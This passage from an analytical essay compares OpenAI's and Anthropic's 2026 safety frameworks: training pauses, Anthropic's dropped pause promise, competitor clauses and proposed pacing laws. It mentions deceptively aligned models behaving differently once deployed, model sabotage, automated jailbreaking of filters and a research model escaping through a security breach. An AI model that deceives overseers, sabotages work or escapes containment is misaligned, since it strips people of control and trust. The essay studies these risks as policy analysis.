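| Research | In training and testing systems | Sealed environments with no live internet, and fast shutdown |
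| Internal deployment | Among OpenAI's staff | Tests of alignment before use, and close monitoring during it |
| External deployment | Among customers and the public | Protections against misuse and misalignment at large scale |

This is close to a pure training-and-deployment policy. A review before internal deployment addresses the gap that Stix and colleagues described, because the company must examine the model before its engineers start relying on it. In the example of the January model, the review would happen in January.

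The protections also differ by stage, which makes sense because the dangers do too. A research model may not have learned to behave well yet, so OpenAI relies mainly on isolating it. Staff can't do much useful work with an isolated model, so the company needs evidence about how the model behaves before giving them access. Releasing the model to customers adds the risk that strangers will misuse it.

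This arrangement is weakest at the step from research to internal use. A model that behaves well in a sealed test environment may behave differently with real tools and deadlines, and a deceptively aligned model would do so on purpose. OpenAI's monitoring of staff use is supposed to catch what the review misses. Its July results are somewhat encouraging, but they came from a small set of replayed sessions in which the company already knew the model had misbehaved.

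It is unclear whether OpenAI has published its rewritten Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, and on 28 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". This matters because a company can change a practice more quietly than a formal commitment. Version 2 of the framework has named advisers, thresholds and a board committee that oversees decisions, and people can accuse OpenAI of breaking it. A description of how OpenAI currently manages risk gives them less to hold it to. However, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that OpenAI had also begun letting outside groups assess its systems from within.

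### What caused each pause?

Critics of the early policies doubted that a safety framework would ever make a company stop training. OpenAI stopped some of its training more than once in 2026, but the written framework explains only part of this.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Main cause | Role of the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The incident | None that OpenAI cited |
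| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Test results | Direct, through the Critical threshold |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The incident, along with Astra's results | Partial |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | A decision to demand stronger security and more evidence of alignment | Indirect at most |
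| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | A breach that disproved part of a safety case | None that OpenAI cited |

The best evidence that written thresholds are useful is what happened on 7 August. OpenAI had described a dangerous level of hacking ability more than a year earlier, so when the test results came in, its staff didn't have to argue first about what counted as dangerous. They reached their conclusion one night and announced restrictions the next day. They also acted when they could not rule out the Critical level, earlier than a strict reading of "reaches" would require.

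The halting clause itself had less effect. OpenAI never stopped work on Astra altogether, because it already had stricter controls to announce when it warned of the risk. By the time it formally designated the model Critical, the large training run had resumed. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain before applying the clause, there would have been almost no work left to halt.

OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in slightly different ways. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's results, and added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. On 1 September it said the pause followed the incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. These accounts can both be true, but they make it hard to tell what OpenAI would have done if Astra had crossed the threshold when there was no break-in to explain to the public. A Critical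 model at a company with no recent accident would test the framework more clearly.

OpenAI probably delayed its largest training run more because of its managers' judgement than because of the framework or the incident. It wanted smaller experiments and more evidence of alignment first, although version 2 did not require either for a run of that size. The run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI was slowing down the successors as well as the model it had tested. The halting clause was unclear about whether "further development" covered successors, but OpenAI acted as if it did.

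According to METR, the halting conditions in safety frameworks apply when a developer's protections are insufficient to manage the risks. All five pauses fit that description, but only one clearly began with a threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance. In the September case, the company learned that its protections were insufficient when they failed.

### How close is this to a scaling policy?

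OpenAI's conduct looked a lot like what Anthropic had promised in 2023. When its protections fell behind its models, it paused some of the training until the protections improved. The pauses also caused little disruption. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work in August and still released its most capable model within a month of its warning.

OpenAI was stricter in one respect than version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which would end a pause once the security was ready. OpenAI fixed its security in September and still refused to resume training the model that had got out. It also asked for evidence of aligned behaviour before restarting its largest run. Both decisions depended on how models behaved, as the critics had wanted. However, OpenAI's two August posts and *Path to Astra* don't state how much evidence would be enough.

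However, the pauses were narrower than a halt to scaling. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and tool use but did not mention pausing pretraining, the stage in which companies build larger models. The September announcement covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use", which could mean all training or only training that involves tools. If it meant only training that involves tools, OpenAI could have kept pretraining a bigger model throughout.

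A scaling policy is also supposed to bind a company before it comes under pressure. OpenAI did more in 2026 than its framework required, which was good for safety that year but is weaker evidence of what it would do next time. Suppose that in 2027 a rival is a month ahead and another research model gets through a small gap in the network. OpenAI could stop everything again, or it could fix the gap overnight and continue. The rules would allow either choice unless the new framework specifies which failures require a pause and who can end it.

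Even well-written stage rules would not require a company to explain why it should build a much more capable model, which was the question Soares and Mowshowitz cared about most. A company could satisfy the rules by training each model in a sealed environment, reviewing it before staff use it, and reviewing it again before release. It could then do the same with a much more capable model.

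## What did Anthropic change in 2026, and why?

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause before OpenAI began pausing parts of its training in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced almost all of the earlier rules about when to stop. Under the new version, Anthropic maintains certain safeguards whatever its rivals do, recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, publishes goals for its safety work, and reports every few months on how dangerous its models are.

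### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

For each capability threshold, version 3.0 has two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out one set regardless of what other companies do. It thinks every leading developer would need to adopt the other set to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| A model that can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
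|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 ones | Argue convincingly that the model doesn't make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security that keeps out state-backed thieves |
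| Commit serious sabotage, because a company relies on it and gives it wide access | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | Argue convincingly that the model won't do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams | Do security research, log all critical development work, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports | Argue convincingly that no catastrophe will come from state-backed thieves, malicious insiders or the model itself |

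Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but doesn't guarantee it will. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research, where the danger is greatest.

Anthropic says that a developer whose model can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff should be able to keep out thieves backed by the strongest states and prevent even its own chief executive from misusing the model. For its own models at that level, Anthropic plans research projects, logs and reports. It would not have to hold such a model back until the security was good enough, unless its rivals were far behind or had strong protections of their own.

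Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, points out that the company removed nuclear and radiological weapons without explaining why. It also removed cyberattacks, which version 2.2 had listed as a danger to keep under assessment. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer expects these risks to reach catastrophic scale. Six months later, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of a cybersecurity threshold. The same hacking ability would not by itself cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

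### Public goals

The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, most with a target date. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments". It promises to grade itself openly and to try not to lower goals just because it can't meet them.

One of Anthropic's goals was to get better at attacking its own filters. According to *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of finished and abandoned goals, the company decided in February that by 1 January 2027 it would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It met the goal on 6 October. An automated system attacked three generations of the biological-weapons filters, using eight questions that Anthropic had also set for outsiders between April and September. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations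 of filter and question, and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

That is a clear success, although Anthropic both designed and graded the test, and the original goal also covered chemical weapons. The company published the score in October and promised to release details later. Readers can't tell from the score alone how much dangerous help the attackers got past the filters.

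Other goals went less smoothly. In the Roadmap's log of updates, Anthropic (2026) says it postponed part of a project on extremely secure research environments from May to September to free people for more basic security work. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, though it had not focused on the planned physical security. In October it retired its only alignment goal, having tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had not yet chosen a replacement.

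These explanations are reasonable and unusually open. But when Anthropic fell short, it only had to explain itself on a web page, whereas under version 2.2, unfinished security could stop a training run.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic must also publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the public ones. It always covers internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

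Anthropic already published test results with its new models. In a Risk Report, it must also connect those results to particular threats and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. This requirement is closer to what Campos wanted in 2023, although Anthropic still hasn't promised to stay below any numerical limit. It also partly meets Soares's demand for a reason before each step up, but Anthropic can give its reason afterwards.

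If Anthropic thinks AI is creating a high risk across the industry and defends its own models partly by arguing that they add little to that risk, it must also compare itself with its rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. Under version 2.2 they had to inform both before deploying a model.

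Version 3.0 requires outside review of a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks for a public critique within 30 days. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models required outside review yet, but that it was already running trials.

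### What happened to the promise to pause?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 omits that sentence and most of the rules that put it into practice.

| Promise in version 2.2 | What version 3.0 did with it |
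|---|---|
| Pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is ready | Dropped |
| Withdraw a model or delete its weights if even stopgap protections fail | Dropped |
| Describe the safeguards for any new threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it | Dropped |
| Prepare for a training pause and run exercises | Dropped |
| Have security against state-level thieves for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress | Weakened to a recommendation for the industry |
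| Make a written case that misaligned goals pose an acceptable risk, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Weakened: the threshold has gone, but Risk Reports cover the subject |
| Consider full testing after each fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months | Weakened: Anthropic reports on a calendar, with extra analysis for much stronger models |
| Maintain ASL-3 protections for models that need them | Kept, whatever rivals do |
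| Have the board approve changes to the policy, take anonymous reports from staff, and commission a yearly compliance review | Kept |

Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had, as Williams and Freund stress, but it changed what happens if one lapses. Under version 2.2, a lapse in ASL-3 security could stop training, while version 3.0 requires Anthropic to report the change and try to keep the risk from rising significantly. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep the promises that don't depend on what its rivals do.

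On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. This probably didn't save it from a pause, since crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which it had, and a written case, which it had already begun to prepare in another form. But the removal did spare the company from having to declare that its model had crossed the threshold.

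### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the following months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, was still the latest version in early December.

After readers objected that the policy didn't include a pause, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it. Under the current wording, it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is fair, because it could already pause without the policy saying so.

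More importantly, version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Version 3.4, however, reduced openness inside the company. Everyone with regular clearance used to get complete reports. Now at least 200 employees get them, and the rest of those with regular clearance get a version with small cuts. Anthropic wanted to protect its most sensitive information as it grew, but fewer people can now spot a misleading omission.

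Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. That seems harder to meet than the old test, which was whether the model could "significantly" help such a team. But the threshold now covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 covered only far more damaging ones.

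Anthropic had the most trouble with the automated-research threshold. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress into one. This could have meant either that AI progress itself doubled or that researchers got twice as much done. Anthropic now specifies that AI progress itself must double. If models normally improve ninefold a year in effective compute, doubling that pace means they improve 81-fold (9²) in a year.

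Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold only if the pace of progress is double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old speed and AI tools brought it back up, AI would have doubled the pace, but the model wouldn't have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress at a steady speed may well stay steady, and it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

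A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Below that threshold, AI could do a very large share of the company's research without triggering a compulsory outside review.

### Why did Anthropic give up the promise?

Anthropic thinks the old policy pushed it to build better filters, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act.

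Anthropic found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

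Meanwhile, governments moved slowly, and the safeguards for the next thresholds looked unachievable for one company alone. Anthropic's example is that RAND judges the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". The example is slightly misleading, because version 3.0, like Google DeepMind's framework, recommends roughly one level lower, even for automated research.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He goes further than the official case, arguing that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of RSPs. He says they were supposed to give companies urgent deadlines for building safeguards, try out rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

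Karnofsky thinks deadlines work when a goal is hard but achievable, as it was for the filters. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need security against state attackers within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have it by then without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the deadline never arrived, but they no longer had the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work.

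He may have been too pessimistic about what staff could achieve. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and was planning to run some of its systems in isolated environments soon. These steps fall well short of stopping a determined state, but they show that estimates of what is achievable can change within months.

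Karnofsky also says that under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have greatly damaged Anthropic, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards more advanced than they were, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

This problem affects any scaling policy, because the more money a company would lose if a model reached a threshold, the more reason its staff have to conclude that it hasn't. One solution is to remove that loss, and another would be to let someone with no financial stake decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic replies that no established organisation does this work, but that is a reason to help create one.

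### Would pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky adds that some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He thinks that because the evidence is still ambiguous, a company that paused would look alarmist and might find it harder to persuade anyone later.

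Whether this is right depends on how much Anthropic's presence reduces the danger from its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and those of two rivals have a 3% chance each. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 6.9%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5.9%. Stopping raises the total risk only if it pushes each rival's risk above about 3.5%, for instance because Anthropic's safety research ends or its customers move to companies with weaker protections. Anthropic thinks such effects could outweigh the benefit of stopping, but neither the policy nor the announcement contains an estimate of their size.

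OpenAI's pauses in August did not prevent it from releasing Astra in early September, so one company can pause briefly without losing its position. But the pauses Karnofsky feared could have lasted years, and OpenAI's experience is weak evidence about pauses that long.

He accepts that a company could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, and has written privately about what they might be. He objects to promising such a pause in advance, because nobody can specify those circumstances well enough. This is a serious difficulty, but a company that waits until the moment comes will have to decide under the commercial pressure that the promise was meant to resist.

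### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April 2026, he objects that people relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept a bad promise regardless of the consequences, and he thanks the company for announcing the change openly instead of quietly ignoring its rules later.

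As Karnofsky points out, the policy always allowed revision. Anthropic's board could change it, and since version 2.0 a footnote had allowed an exception for competitors' actions. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding commitment.

This is correct as a defence of the procedure. Anthropic followed its own rules for amending the policy and published the new version. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year, so the process wasn't casual. But Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy rather than relying on the footnote, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while less careful ones continue, had "not yet arisen".

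A right to revise a promise also doesn't settle whether people could reasonably rely on it. Suppose an employer's handbook promises six months' notice of redundancies but also lets the employer change the handbook. If the employer cuts the notice to a week, it has broken no rule, but workers who turned down other jobs because of the promise still have a fair complaint.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's staff encouraged such reliance. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, and that they were ready to pause if they couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports the new version, concedes that the first policy and many employees' statements made the commitments look much firmer than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and accepts some of the blame.

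Mowshowitz also cites Hubinger's scornful 2023 reply to people who doubted that the policy had clear conditions for pausing. This example is weaker, because Hubinger says he was only describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change, and Thomas agrees that critics have taken the comment out of context.

Anthropic's own description of the old policy doesn't help its defence, because it matches how critics had understood the promise. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that it had "committed" to reducing risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. This description overlooks the footnote.

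Habryka thinks both sides are right. In his view, the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it, so the company was correct to abandon it, but people should still hold it responsible for breaking a promise. This seems the fairest verdict. Mowshowitz draws the practical consequence that people should now read Anthropic's "commitments" as statements of what it intends to do. In his second post on version 3, he calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

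Williams and Freund are more favourable, though their first reaction was negative. They see three choices that Anthropic had:

- Keep the promise and actually pause, which in the company's view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research.
- Keep the promise and use the exception for rivals when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.
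- Drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they value the new reports because no other leading company explains its decisions, including those about internal models, in such a structured way.

Karnofsky's objections leave out a middle course. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause for safeguards that might take years and kept it for those it could restore within weeks or months, such as its existing ASL-3 security. The objections are much weaker against a pause that short.

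Williams and Freund still have substantial worries. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, had a related fear of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. In the months that followed, there was little sign of this at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which both tightened some of their rules.

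Williams and Freund argue that if the real obstacle is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, and complains that Anthropic's leaders have rarely said plainly that competition is forcing them to take risks they would rather avoid.

### Is it still a scaling policy?

ARC Evals' 2023 definition of a responsible scaling policy required a developer to state both what it could handle safely and when it would stop. Anthropic still states what it can handle safely, in more detail than before. It sets thresholds, describes its protections and tests its models, and its accountability arrangements are stronger than in 2023.

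Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to pause if it reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. The thresholds still mark where Anthropic thinks the danger grows, but the old rule remains mostly as advice to the industry. By the 2023 definition, version 3.4 therefore outlines a scaling policy for the whole industry but is not a scaling policy for Anthropic itself.

The policy sets few conditions for moving a model from one stage to the next, so it isn't a training-and-deployment policy either. If Anthropic decides that a new model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but its engineers can start using the model before then. Anthropic wrote in an alignment goal it later retired that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the alignment audit is complete. Under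 the rules that OpenAI described in November, the review comes before internal use.

Apart from maintaining its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic's firmest promises are now about what it will tell its board, its staff and the public, so "disclosure policy" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling policy".

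## Should there be several company frameworks or one shared standard?

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because it believes some safety rules work only if rivals follow them too. If so, companies need to agree on those rules, and a better framework at one company can't make up for the lack of agreement. The case for several frameworks was good in 2023 and still partly holds, because companies learn a lot by trying different ways to test and protect models. They learn much less by trying different rules about when to stop, because a company that stops alone may fall behind before anyone can tell whether its rule worked.

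### What companies learn from having several

In 2023 companies had little experience writing safety frameworks, and some of their first rules didn't work. Anthropic later dropped its sixfold safety buffer, and OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model. Each company could correct its mistake alone because it had its own framework. If a shared standard had included either rule, every company would have had to follow it until they all agreed to change it.

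Separate frameworks also make it less likely that every company overlooks the same danger. OpenAI had a threshold ready for Astra's hacking ability, but a shared standard based on Anthropic's list would have had none. (One based on OpenAI's list would have given Anthropic a threshold too, so this argument depends on who writes the standard.)

Companies also release their models in different ways, and Meta's ban on releasing models it rates "high" risk would make little sense for a company that hosts its models and can add filters. This is a fairly weak objection to a shared standard, which could include separate rules for hosted and downloadable models, though that would make it longer.

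Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on a different argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

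Companies borrow from each other's frameworks. In version 2 of its own, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI doesn't mention job candidates as a reason, so it may have read its rivals' documents and liked the ideas.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, which would mislead the other companies. His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and drawing its rivals into the race. Amodei admits there is a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate",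 and on that view the harm from the extra speed outweighs the benefit of the good example.

Another difficulty is that candidates and customers can reward only what they can see, such as a published report or better filters. They can't see whether a company would stop training if a rival were a month behind, and Anthropic's written promise to do so turned out to be poor evidence that it would.

In 2023, Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation. He hoped companies would refine the idea and governments would turn the best elements of each framework into rules for testing and auditing. On this view, having several frameworks is useful mainly for finding out what the shared standard should contain.

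### What goes wrong when each company writes its own

Competition between frameworks doesn't ensure that only the good rules spread, because companies can copy weak rules as easily as strong ones. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy introduced capability and safeguards reports and added a wide exception for competitors' actions. By April 2025 OpenAI had similar reports and an exception of its own, though it may have come up with the exception independently.

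Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to judge its security adequate because it matches what other companies do for similar models. If every company used that test, they would all pass at whatever level of security they shared.

Separate documents are also hard to compare, even when they cover the same danger. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by making progress five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling, measured from a different starting point. OpenAI's policy is probably stricter here, even though its threshold sounds looser, because OpenAI must halt development at that threshold until it has specified protections, while Anthropic mainly has to do more monitoring and reporting.

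The strongest objection to separate frameworks is that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. The job choices of employees like these are supposed to drive Amodei's race to the top, but the signers didn't think companies could solve this problem by themselves.

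### When does a promise to hold back survive competition?

A small example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Every month, companies A and B each choose whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or race ahead. The numbers are each company's gain that month in money and influence.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
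| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose A promises to hold back no matter what B does. B then gets a payoff of 3 by holding back or 4 by racing, so B races. That leaves A with 0, when it could get 1 by breaking its promise. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Now suppose each company promises to hold back for as long as the other does. If B races, A will race too once it finds out. Over a year, B gets 36 by holding back. If it races from the start and A takes *d* months to notice, B gets 4 for each of those months and 1 for each of the rest, or 12 + 3*d* in total. This is less than 36 if *d* is below 8, so with these numbers B does better by keeping its promise as long as A can detect cheating in less than eight months.

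The calculation assumes that B decides at the start of the year. In the last month, B gains by racing because A has no time to respond. A company is in a similar position if it expects that rivals won't be able to catch up once it has automated its research. A conditional promise could therefore fail when the danger is greatest.

The example also leaves out the danger that racing poses to the company itself. If A's leaders thought this danger took more than 1 point off A's gains from racing, holding back would be A's best choice whatever B did, and A would keep even the unconditional promise. Much of the argument between Anthropic and people like Soares is about how large this danger is. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he believes that it can be built safely.

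### What the companies promise about their rivals

Real competitor clauses are conditional promises too, but OpenAI and Anthropic start from opposite ends.

| Clause | When it applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Marginal risk" | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger, on three conditions |
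| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, with "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | It must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | There is "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | It must "meet or exceed" their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
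| Anthropic, better protection elsewhere | There is "strong evidence" that a rival has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | It must make a "significant effort" to match it, but needn't delay |
| Google DeepMind, security rules | Its security falls short of the recommended level | It may still judge the security adequate, for instance because it matches other companies' |

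OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and may loosen them if a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic starts with its own plan and promises to do more if its rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when nobody is sure what the rivals are doing. OpenAI then has to keep its safeguards because it can't confirm that the exception applies, while Anthropic's clauses don't require it to do anything extra. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies and will have to use its best judgement.

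In the two-company example, a company under OpenAI's clause in effect holds back until its rival races, while one under Anthropic's clause about careful rivals holds back once its rival holds back. If two companies that were already racing both adopted Anthropic's clause, each could wait indefinitely for the other to hold back first.

The word "all" weakens Anthropic's clause further, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Suppose five companies have models that can automate research. Four of them, including Anthropic, could make a strong argument for safety, but the fifth couldn't. If Anthropic isn't in the lead, neither of the clauses that could require a delay applies. Whether to pause would be up to Anthropic's managers.

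One careless company can also trigger OpenAI's exception, but OpenAI has to meet three conditions before it uses it:

- It must judge that lowering its safeguards doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must announce publicly that it is doing so.
- It must remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

The last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other, since they can't both be more protective than the other. But it doesn't specify how much more protective OpenAI must be. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still satisfy the condition. Only the judgement about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

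Under OpenAI's framework, rivals can also affect its decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions don't apply to this ordinary decision, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI more willing to approve a model, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce publicly that it had lowered its requirements.

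### From rival frameworks to common rules

By the autumn of 2026, company leaders were openly asking for common rules. Amodei published his first essay on slowing development on 12 September. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

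Nine days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards that work together, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI has also written that the standards should cover when to slow or stop development. None of these statements obliged a company to do anything, but they made it harder to argue that companies would never accept a shared limit.

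Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law with five parts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the details:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
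- **Embedded evaluators:** outside assessors would work within each company with roughly an employee's access.
- **A speed limit:** for 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of its future models.
- **Pacing:** the government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

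The pacing rule resembles the promise in Anthropic's first policy, except that it would bind every frontier company in the country. In the two-company example, such a law would make it much harder for B to get its 4 points by racing while A holds back. Amodei could consistently think both that Anthropic was right to drop the promise and that the government should impose something like it on everyone.

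He wants the law to set a minimum standard, so that states could still pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees. Companies could also try better tests and safeguards beyond that minimum, which would keep the main benefit of having several frameworks.

But an American law can't bind a Chinese company. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks doing so probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. His September essay proposed coordinating with China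 on safety, but only as the last of three steps and together with continued controls on chip exports.

### How much time would the delays buy?

Anthropic also took some steps alone. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the proposed speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for other work, such as safety research.

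Two groups have estimated how much these measures would slow things down:

| Measure | Estimate by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | Lifland | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |
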